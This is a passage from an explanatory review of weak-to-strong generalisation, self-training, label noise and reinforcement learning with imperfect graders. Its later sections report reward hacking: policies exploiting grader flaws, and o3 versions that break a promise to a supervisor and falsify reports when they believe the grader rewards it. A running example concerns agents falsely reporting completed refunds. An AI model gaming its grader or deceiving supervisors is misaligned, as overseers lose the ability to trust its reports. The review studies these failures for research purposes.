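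Yao and colleagues also found that a student's success closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the right answer from its activations (*R*² of about 0.90 in one case). This is partly to be expected, because their student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model and could do well only if a linear layer could find the answer in that model's activations.

Their theory gives a reason for the early failures. Suppose the right answer depends on a single direction among *d* possible ones, with no simple overall trend. A student that starts in a random direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the right one, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. That signal is too weak for training to amplify, even with true labels. Pretraining can start the student close enough for the labels to move it closer, until the labeler's consistent errors stop further progress.

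Pretraining isn't always required. The small network that Oh and colleagues trained on artificial data started from random weights and still learned the hard cue from weak labels. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student between these extremes. Pretraining has narrowed the relevant direction down to a small region with *s* dimensions, but the student doesn't know where in the region it lies. Weak labels can then find it, and the number required grows as *s*^(3/2), whatever the total number of dimensions. With *s* = 100 and 10,000 dimensions in all, this is on the order of 1,000 labels, whereas a student without the prior knowledge would need at least on the order of 10,000. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

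The result requires nearly all the training examples to fall inside the region, and its upper bound on the student's error is never lower than the labeler's error. It therefore explains how faulty labels can bring out an ability easily, but not how the student becomes better at it than the labeler.

Some experimental evidence suggests that weak labels reorganise what a student already knows. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on true labels to read answers from the student's last layer. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% after it had trained on weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the student on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels made the correct answers easier for a linear probe to read, including answers that contradicted the labeler.

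### Chess and competition maths

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a few fixed answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students to produce chess moves and solve competition maths problems, where a guess is much less likely to be right.

In chess, Qwen3-14B was trained on 50,000 positions labelled by a small Qwen model that solved 6.9% of puzzles. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0% to 38.1%, close to the 39.9% it reached with true labels. This rise is weak evidence that the labels taught it chess. The untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so their scores are a poor measure of how much chess they knew.

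The amount of data needed doesn't settle the question either. With true labels, a smaller student solved only 4.0% of puzzles after training on 5,000 positions but 28.4% after 10,000. The labels may have taught it the ability, since an ability already present should have appeared sooner. Another possible explanation is that 5,000 positions, in batches of 128, allowed only about 40 updates, which may have been too few even to learn the format.

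In maths, the students trained by reinforcement learning, with the labeler's answers as the answer key. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved 18.9% of problems from the AIME, an American school competition. After training, it did about equally well whichever model had supplied the answers:

| Labeler | Labeler's AIME score | Student after weak labels | Student after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
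| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% |

If the student were learning maths from the answers, a labeler with four times the score should have helped more, although the number of training problems also differed between rows. Qwen models are known to improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness, so the training procedure may account for much of the gain.

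Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, which is less prone to this, using Gemma 3 1B as the labeler and an easier set of problems. Training on 500 unfiltered weak labels reduced the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on true labels raised it to 51.7%. The labeler scored 43.5%, almost as much as the untrained student, so this was a harder case for weak labels than the AIME one. Still, the training procedure didn't make up for the poor labels.

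A company can check its own detector for the same problem by training a second copy of the student on shuffled labels. Shuffling the 10,000 weak labels among the transcripts keeps their format and the share of flags but breaks their connection to what the agents did. If the shuffled labels help about as much as the real ones, the student is probably only learning how to answer. If only the real ones help, the company can train a third copy on 50 of them to see whether the student had to be taught the task or only had to find out which task it was meant to do.

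## Can a model improve by training on its own labels?

A model can improve by training on its own labels, but the methods that achieve this change something between labelling and retraining. Without a change, the model seems to have nothing to learn, because it already agrees with every label it has just produced. These methods may discard some of the labels, add new examples, distort the inputs, penalise complicated solutions or require the labels to be consistent with one another.

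### Predict, filter, retrain

*Self-training* usually starts with a model trained on a small set of trusted labels. It then repeats three steps:

1. The model predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for a large set of unlabelled examples.
2. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about.
3. It retrains on those, often together with the trusted labels.

Suppose each transcript has a single score. Honest transcripts score anywhere from 0 to 4, false reports score from 6 to 10, and there are as many honest transcripts as false reports. The model uses a few trusted labels to set its boundary at 3, and flags everything above it. It wrongly flags a quarter of the honest transcripts, so its overall error rate is 12.5%.

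Suppose retraining puts the boundary halfway between the average scores of the flagged and unflagged transcripts. The unflagged ones average 1.5. The flagged ones average 7.1, because false reports outnumber misflagged honest transcripts by four to one. The new boundary is 4.3, which lies in the gap between the honest transcripts and the false reports, so the error falls to zero. The next round moves the boundary to 5, where it stays. Filtering speeds this up. If the model first dropped every transcript within 1 point of its boundary, it would drop all the mislabeled ones, and the boundary would move straight to 4.5.

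Retraining a model on its own labels can preserve its early mistakes. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 false reports are about hotels and the other 1,000 are about flights, while 4,000 of the 5,000 honest transcripts are about flights and the other 1,000 are about hotels. Suppose also that the model separates hotels from flights far more widely than it separates false reports from honest ones. From a few trusted labels, it may learn to flag everything about hotels, which makes it 80% accurate. Its boundary already lies in the wide gap between hotels and flights, so retraining doesn't move it, and the model still makes all 2,000 mistakes. Filtering by confidence doesn't help, because the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

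In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term "confirmation bias" for a model's overfitting to its own wrong labels. They reduced it by putting a minimum number of trusted labels in every training batch and by training on blends of pairs of examples.

Real clusters often overlap. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) derives a formula for the error when the data form two bell-shaped clusters with many features. If the best possible classifier has a 9% error and the starting model has 25%, the formula gives 12% after one round and just over 9% after two, assuming unlimited unlabelled data. If each round has only as many new examples as there are features, the error stalls at about 15%, and a model that started below 15% would get worse. Oymak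 and Gulcu also show that when there is no gap between the centres of the clusters, self-training with plain least squares can get stuck, though a ridge penalty or early stopping can help.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* that self-training on a similar problem gets as close as we like to the best possible classifier if the starting error is below a fixed constant. For bell-shaped clusters, the constant in their proof is less than 0.2%, so we can't use it to judge how good a starting model has to be in practice.

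### From pseudo-labels to guarantees

Frei and colleagues trace the idea of training a model on its own labels to Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995, and the word "pseudo-label" to Lee in 2013. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known later success with image classifiers. A model trained on labelled images produced pseudo-labels for 300 million others. A larger model then trained on both sets and produced the labels for the next round.

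The labeler saw clean images, while the student trained on distorted ones with parts of its network randomly switched off. This produced 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, 2 points above the previous best. On a set of unusually difficult images, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 83.7%. Because the student models also got larger, self-training alone may not account for the whole gain.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave a guarantee for deep networks that helps explain why distortion is useful. Their student has to match the pseudo-labels and also give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an example. They assume that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong. They also assume a form of expansion, in which any small enough group of examples has a neighbourhood more than three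 times its own size. If the neighbourhood is *c* times as large, then

student's error ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] × pseudo-labels' error + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of examples that a small alteration could turn into a different class. In this formula, *c* can't exceed 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, *c* is therefore at most 5, and with well-separated classes the bound is 10%. One round can thus halve the error without any new trusted labels. The hotel example doesn't contradict this, because there the wrongly labelled transcripts have few correctly labelled neighbours.

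### Self-distillation

In *self-distillation*, a model predicts a score for each of its training examples, and a fresh copy trains on those scores, with no filter or new examples. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) shows that each round strengthens the effect of the existing training penalty.

Ridge regression, which fits numbers while penalising large weights, is a simple case. We can split the labels into components, which are patterns across the training examples. The strength *d* of a component measures how easily the model can reproduce it, and λ is the size of the penalty. Each round of training keeps a fraction *d*/(*d* + λ) of the component. With λ = 1, this fraction is 0.9 for a strong component with *d* = 9 and 0.2 for a weak one with *d* = 0.25. Counting the first fit to the original labels as round one, the model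 keeps:

| Round | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 35% | almost nothing |

A single fit with a larger penalty would remove less of the weak component. To keep 81% of the strong component, it would need a λ of about 2.1, and it would then keep 11% of the weak component instead of 4%. With no penalty, the model keeps all of every component, so each copy reproduces the one before it.

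Self-distillation helps when the weak components are mostly noise. Suppose the truth is a strong component of size 2, and the labels add noise of size 3 in a weak one. The squared error falls from 9 in the labels to 0.40 after one round and 0.16 after two, then rises to 0.29 after three. By then almost no noise is left, but each round still removes a tenth of the remaining signal.

The second round removes nearly all of the weak component, even if it is real, such as a rare kind of false report. If the labeler's mistake is a strong component, 81% of the mistake remains.

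Mobahi and colleagues fix how closely each copy must fit its labels, so the penalty varies. The predictions shrink every round until a model that outputs zero for every input fits them closely enough, and the solution then collapses to zero. When they ran many rounds of self-distillation on image classifiers, accuracy on new images first rose and then fell, as the theory predicts.

### Labels that predict one another

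Pretrained language models can label their own data without any trusted labels, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* or ICM, looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Each probability is the one the model assigns to label *yᵢ* for example *xᵢ* when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can identify. α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of this sum relative to contradictions.

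The second term is needed because a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict. The contradictions are simple. For instance, two different answers to the same maths question can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
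2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

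A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when *T* is 10, but only 14% when *T* is 1. The search can therefore recover from a poor start, and it accepts fewer such changes later. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

They then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. Accuracy on new examples, in percent, was:

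| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the better response | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The model's own labels were better for training than GPT-4o's on all four tasks. On the third task, they were also better than labels from crowd workers. They also outperformed an equally accurate set of labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect the reason is that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, so even the wrong ones do little to obscure what the task is.

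In a larger test, a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses. A reward model trained on these labels was then used to train a chat assistant. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. However, another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison lacks an independent standard of truth.

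### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that favouring coherent answers is a form of regularisation. It works well when the model's expectations are close to how the world produces the answers. Their accuracy guarantee is for a setting with some true labels, so it doesn't show that a model can do without them.

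ICM's score differs from joint probability because it conditions every label on all the others. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that two claims are both true, almost a 99% chance that both are false, and almost no chance that only one is true. Each label is then nearly certain given the other, whether both are "true" or both are "false", so ICM scores the two sets almost equally, even though the second is about 99 times as probable. A set of labels can therefore score well under ICM even if the model gives it a low joint probability.

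A coherent answer also isn't necessarily the one we want. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that no method it tested worked reliably when something else in the data was more noticeable than the truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses this flexibility by having ICM generate examples that steer a model towards a particular group's values.

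### A cheaper way to get similar labels

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same tasks. In one of these, *bootstrapped few-shot labelling*, the model first labels some examples without help. Eight of these examples, four labelled "true" and four "false", go into the prompt as worked examples while the model labels a new batch. Examples from that batch, with their labels, then go into a longer prompt of up to 128 examples.

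Worked examples with random labels, which still show the model the task and the answer format, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a plain prompt and a prompt full of true labels. Bootstrapping and removing contradictions raised this to between 83% and 100%. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one trained on true labels.

Bootstrapping is also much faster. Each ICM step runs the model on every example labelled so far, so labelling 1,000 examples takes at least about 500,000 runs. Bootstrapping needs only a few runs per example. With a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

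Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. On the task of choosing the better response, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with trusted labels could stop at the peak, but ICM is meant for people who have none.

On the misconceptions task, the rule for contradictions leaked information about the true labels, because it forces answers to the same question to share a label whenever their *true* labels match. If one answer is obviously false, the method can learn that several less obvious ones are false too. The 90.9% in the table above is therefore probably too high.

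When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose by about 10 points with true labels but mostly didn't improve with the model's own labels. Some runs with the model's own labels fell to 50% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, instead of relabelling with the updated model during training, prevented this drop, but the extra data still didn't improve accuracy.

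### Why repetition can damage a model

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can occur when successive generative models train on the output of earlier ones. Self-training usually keeps real inputs and replaces only the labels, but a model that also writes its own inputs can end up training on no real data.

One cause is that rare cases disappear. Suppose 1% of cases are of some unusual kind, and each generation trains on 100 examples from the last. A given set has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and if that happens, no later generation can learn about them. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this loss and the narrowing of the model's behaviour that goes with it.

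Small errors also accumulate. If each generation estimates an average from 100 outputs of the previous one, its estimate contains all the earlier sampling errors plus a new one. After ten generations, the expected squared error is ten times the first generation's. If each generation instead trains on the original data plus all the outputs so far, each new error has less influence. The expected squared error is then 1.55 times the first generation's after ten generations, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

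This agrees with the studies surveyed in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which found that training only on the previous model's output leads to severe collapse and that mixing in clean data reduces it for many kinds of model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses keeping enough real data and warns that recovery after a collapse is nearly impossible.

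Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model that stops improving has not necessarily become worse. The paper also cites work arguing that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups.

A model trained on its own labels can get worse even when the inputs are real. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained a model to write radiology reports from chest X-rays. The first generation learned from doctors' reports, and each of the next four learned from reports that the previous generation had written for the same real X-rays. As the title indicates, the reports lost variety and became less reliable for diagnosis.

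### What an outside check adds

A confidence filter can remove only low-confidence mistakes, but an outside check can also remove high-confidence ones. In the hotel example, comparing each label with the refund database would expose all 2,000 mistakes.

A check that only accepts or rejects answers can improve a model without revealing the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 10, the model always says 12, and the check accepts anything within 1 of the truth. The check rejects every answer, so the model learns nothing. If the model's answers instead vary randomly, spread evenly from 8 to 16, the check accepts the quarter of them between 9 and 11. Those average 10, so training on them corrects the error.

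Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed this process in linear regression, with a check that measures errors exactly. When the check is strict compared with the random variation, and enough answers pass, the contribution of the model's original error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. When the check is loose, that contribution can't shrink quickly. Too much variation also hurts, because fewer answers pass and the model has less to train on.

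Stricter checking isn't always better. If training updates only some of the model's weights, errors in the frozen weights remain and affect which answers pass the check. Tightening the check then reduces the model's error at first, but can eventually increase it because too few answers pass. Sheen and Zhou found no such trade-off when training updates all the weights.

These results assume a check that is never wrong. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Feng and colleagues that, with a precise enough check, training on synthetic data can beat training on real data alone. But the paper warns that people often have only their own local data to select with, which biases the selection. For example, if the company kept only the labels that fit its past flight bookings, it could throw away correct labels for hotels, and each round of retraining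 would make the detector worse on hotels.

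## When does the student copy the labeler's mistakes?

A student copies its labeler's mistakes when it can easily represent the pattern behind them and no correctly labelled neighbours contradict that pattern.

Suppose the company's labeler marks a report as honest whenever the agent sounds confident. Of the 5,000 false reports, 2,000 sound confident, so the labeler wrongly marks them as honest. It labels the other 8,000 transcripts correctly.

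A student that reads only the database log can't tell confident false reports from hesitant ones. Since 60% of the false reports are labeled correctly, the student fits the labels best by flagging every false report, which corrects all 2,000 of the labeler's mistakes. But a student that also detects the agent's tone can match every label with the rule "flag a missing refund unless the agent sounds confident". The correct rule, which is to flag every missing refund, contradicts 2,000 labels, so enough training will favour the rule that depends on tone.

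If 3,000 of the 5,000 false reports sounded confident, even the student that reads only the log would flag none of the 5,000, because most would have the wrong label.

### How much students imitate their labelers

Burns and colleagues measured imitation in two ways. First, they tracked the student's accuracy on true labels during training. When the student was much larger than its labeler and was trained to predict which chatbot response people prefer, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it was learning patterns in the labeler's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

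Stopping training at the peak would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language datasets. But finding the peak requires true labels. On the language datasets, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

The second measure was how often the student gave the labeler's answer on new examples. In these experiments, this rate was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the labeler's mistakes.

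Larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This may just be because a small labeler's mistakes are hard to predict, so Burns and colleagues also made artificial labelers that were easier to imitate.

In one experiment, the students were linear classifiers that used a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to judge answers to science questions. The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

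- Some came from a labeler that used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student barely improved on it.
- Others were just as accurate, but their errors were random. The student became much more accurate than these labels.
- The third kind came from a labeler with 300 of the student's features, with random errors added on top. The student ended up about as accurate as that labeler had been before the random errors, so it removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

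The researchers also changed which true labels they flipped while keeping the error rate the same. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real labeler's mistakes. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

In the most extreme test, every prompt ended with the labeler's answer and a question about what the student thought. The performance gap recovered averaged 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original prompts. With the loss term that rewards confidence, it was only 0.046, down from about 0.8. In the refund example, the agent's tone works much like the added text, because together with the log it reveals the labeler's answer.

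### When something is more noticeable than the truth

A model can make similar mistakes without a labeler to copy. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to test methods that get answers from a pretrained model without any true labels for the task.

Some of the methods used prompts, including the bootstrapped few-shot labelling described earlier. Others used *probes*, which are small classifiers that read an answer from a model's activations. The researchers trained these in three main ways:

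- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) pairs each claim followed by "yes" with the same claim followed by "no", and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two confident, opposite scores.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these pairs differ most.
- Easy-to-hard training uses true labels from an easy task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, and applies the resulting probe to the harder task.

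The first challenge introduced a feature more noticeable than the truth. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem after being told that a professor agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

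The same failure occurred on real text. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy; the only exceptions combined many PCA probes. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, all methods except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. A refund detector could similarly end up responding to a confident tone.

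The second challenge was unbalanced training data, which is normal in monitoring. Only about 6% of Advani's customer-service transcripts, for example, were false successes. Canavan and colleagues used safe and malicious sequences of ten computer commands. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random malicious sequence gets a higher suspicion score than a random safe one (0.5 for guessing).

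When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always hurt. On maths problems, CCS and PCA probes did worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

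The third challenge was statements that are neither true nor false. The researchers mixed political value statements with maths solutions. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value statements scores in between. They calculated how much of the total variance in scores came from the maths solutions. The ideal is close to 100%, and a method that scores both kinds of claim alike gets 50%. Methods without true labels for the task all stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, because they gave the value statements scores about as extreme as those for the maths solutions.

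Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, giving each a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the probes already combined. They also tried weighting the combined probes by their performance on the easy task. The second remedy trained a single probe on both the easy task's true labels and the CCS objective. These methods sometimes did better than the others, but none was reliable across the three challenges. Weighting by agreement can't help much if most of the probes have picked up the same distraction.

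The study didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and few real datasets mix arithmetic with political values. Still, people would use these methods mainly where they have no true labels, so they might not notice such a failure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also copy traits that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A model instructed to love owls continues sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune another copy of the model on the rest. That copy also comes to prefer owls.

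Cloud and colleagues explain this by the two models' shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument shows why the content of the data hardly matters. Let the student's weights be θ and the labeler's be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that produced the trait. On any input *x*, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to

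*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)δ

The dot product of this change and δ is |*J*(*x*)δ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the labeler on any input therefore either moves the student partly towards the labeler's weights or doesn't move it at all. If the models start from different weights, δ is no longer small, and the argument fails.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. The study used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, it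 happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Shared starting weights therefore make the effect much stronger but aren't strictly necessary.

Blank and colleagues found that the instruction shifts the labeler's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the labeler's activations as it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which may explain why traits rarely pass between them.

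The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common kind of adapter. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues got the effect in a 160-million-parameter model when they fine-tuned all its weights, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

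A sequence of numbers can carry much more information than a label. So in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote the sequences, and a biased copy of the same model, the judge, only chose between them. Training the student on these choices moved it towards the judge's favourite animal, and training it on the reversed choices moved it away, though the effect was weak for pandas. The setup was unusually favourable to this effect, because the judge chose whichever sequence its bias made relatively more likely, while an ordinary labeler answers a question about the content.

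Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found similar but very small effects when the student received only a judge's scores for its own outputs. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of output and pair of animals. In several of these, the student still named the same animal. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

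The company's detector is most at risk of this problem if its labeler and student are copies of the same model. But for plain yes/no labels, there is much better evidence for concern about the labeler's ordinary mistakes.

### Why reinforcement learning is harsher

A classifier usually trains on a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes its own answers. A grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The policy's behaviour therefore determines how often the grader's mistakes come up.

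Suppose the company uses its labeler as a grader to train the customer-service agent. At first, half of the agent's answers handle the refund properly, 1% are confident false reports, and the rest are obvious failures. The grader accepts 80% of the proper answers, all of the confident false reports and none of the obvious failures. Suppose also that each round of training changes each kind of answer's share in proportion to its average score.

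The ratio of confident false reports to proper answers then grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. The false reports outnumber proper answers after 18 rounds and make up more than 99% of all answers after 40. Checking the grader on the agent's original answers would have found this mistake in only one answer out of 100.

### Random mistakes by the grader

Random grading mistakes do much less damage. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random mistakes shrink the average difference in score between right and wrong answers by a factor of

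*J* = 1 − FP − FN

When both error rates equal η, *J* is the 1 − 2η from the disagreement identity. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as *J* is positive. If *J* is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the grader. Its average score rose from 49% before training to 89% with accurate grading. The researchers then reversed the test results for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With up to 20% of questions reversed, the score was within 1 point of the score with accurate grading. With 30% reversed, it was about 2 points lower, and with 40% or more, it dropped substantially. These comparisons are uncertain by several points.

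Real graders were less predictable. When a 30-billion-parameter model judged whether the programs would pass, the student's best score was 0.87, against 0.90 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was only 0.70. Each judge was used in one run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more mistakes from the effect of different kinds of mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much noise is safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most results stayed close to those from a fully correct key. But on maths, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and performance was measurably worse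 when 20% to 30% of answers were wrong.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a loss can be small and still measurable. Some of the apparent robustness may come from faulty experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were correct. Some of the experiments also used Qwen models, which can improve even on uninformative rewards, as noted earlier.

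### Mistakes that a policy can exploit

A grading mistake is much more dangerous if the policy can trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately built flaws into a grader. With an accurate grader, the policy solved 85.6% of problems. When the grader also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy solved only 0.6%. When the grader also accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

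The damage depended on how often the policy triggered the flaw at the start and how much better than usual it scored when it did. A confident tone is dangerous on both counts because agents already use it often and the company's grader always accepts it.

Policies also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. In one study from the survey, a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened with phrases typical of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

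Testing a grader before training may not reveal these problems. The survey cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A grader that works well at the start of training could therefore accept a much larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves.

### Models that increasingly follow the grader

Besides learning individual flaws, a policy may also learn the more general skill of working out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training.

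A model that acts to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on the copies than the leadership does.

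Telling a model only what the grader wants would not have been enough, because the model might infer that other people want the same thing. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular group, it usually identified the right group. The exception was a model trained to please users, which followed the grader slightly more than users on three of four tests.

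Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices between the other groups, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

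| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The early version's behaviour depended far less on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

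Learning to cheat on tasks seems to have a similar effect. The researchers compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Beliefs about the grader changed the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

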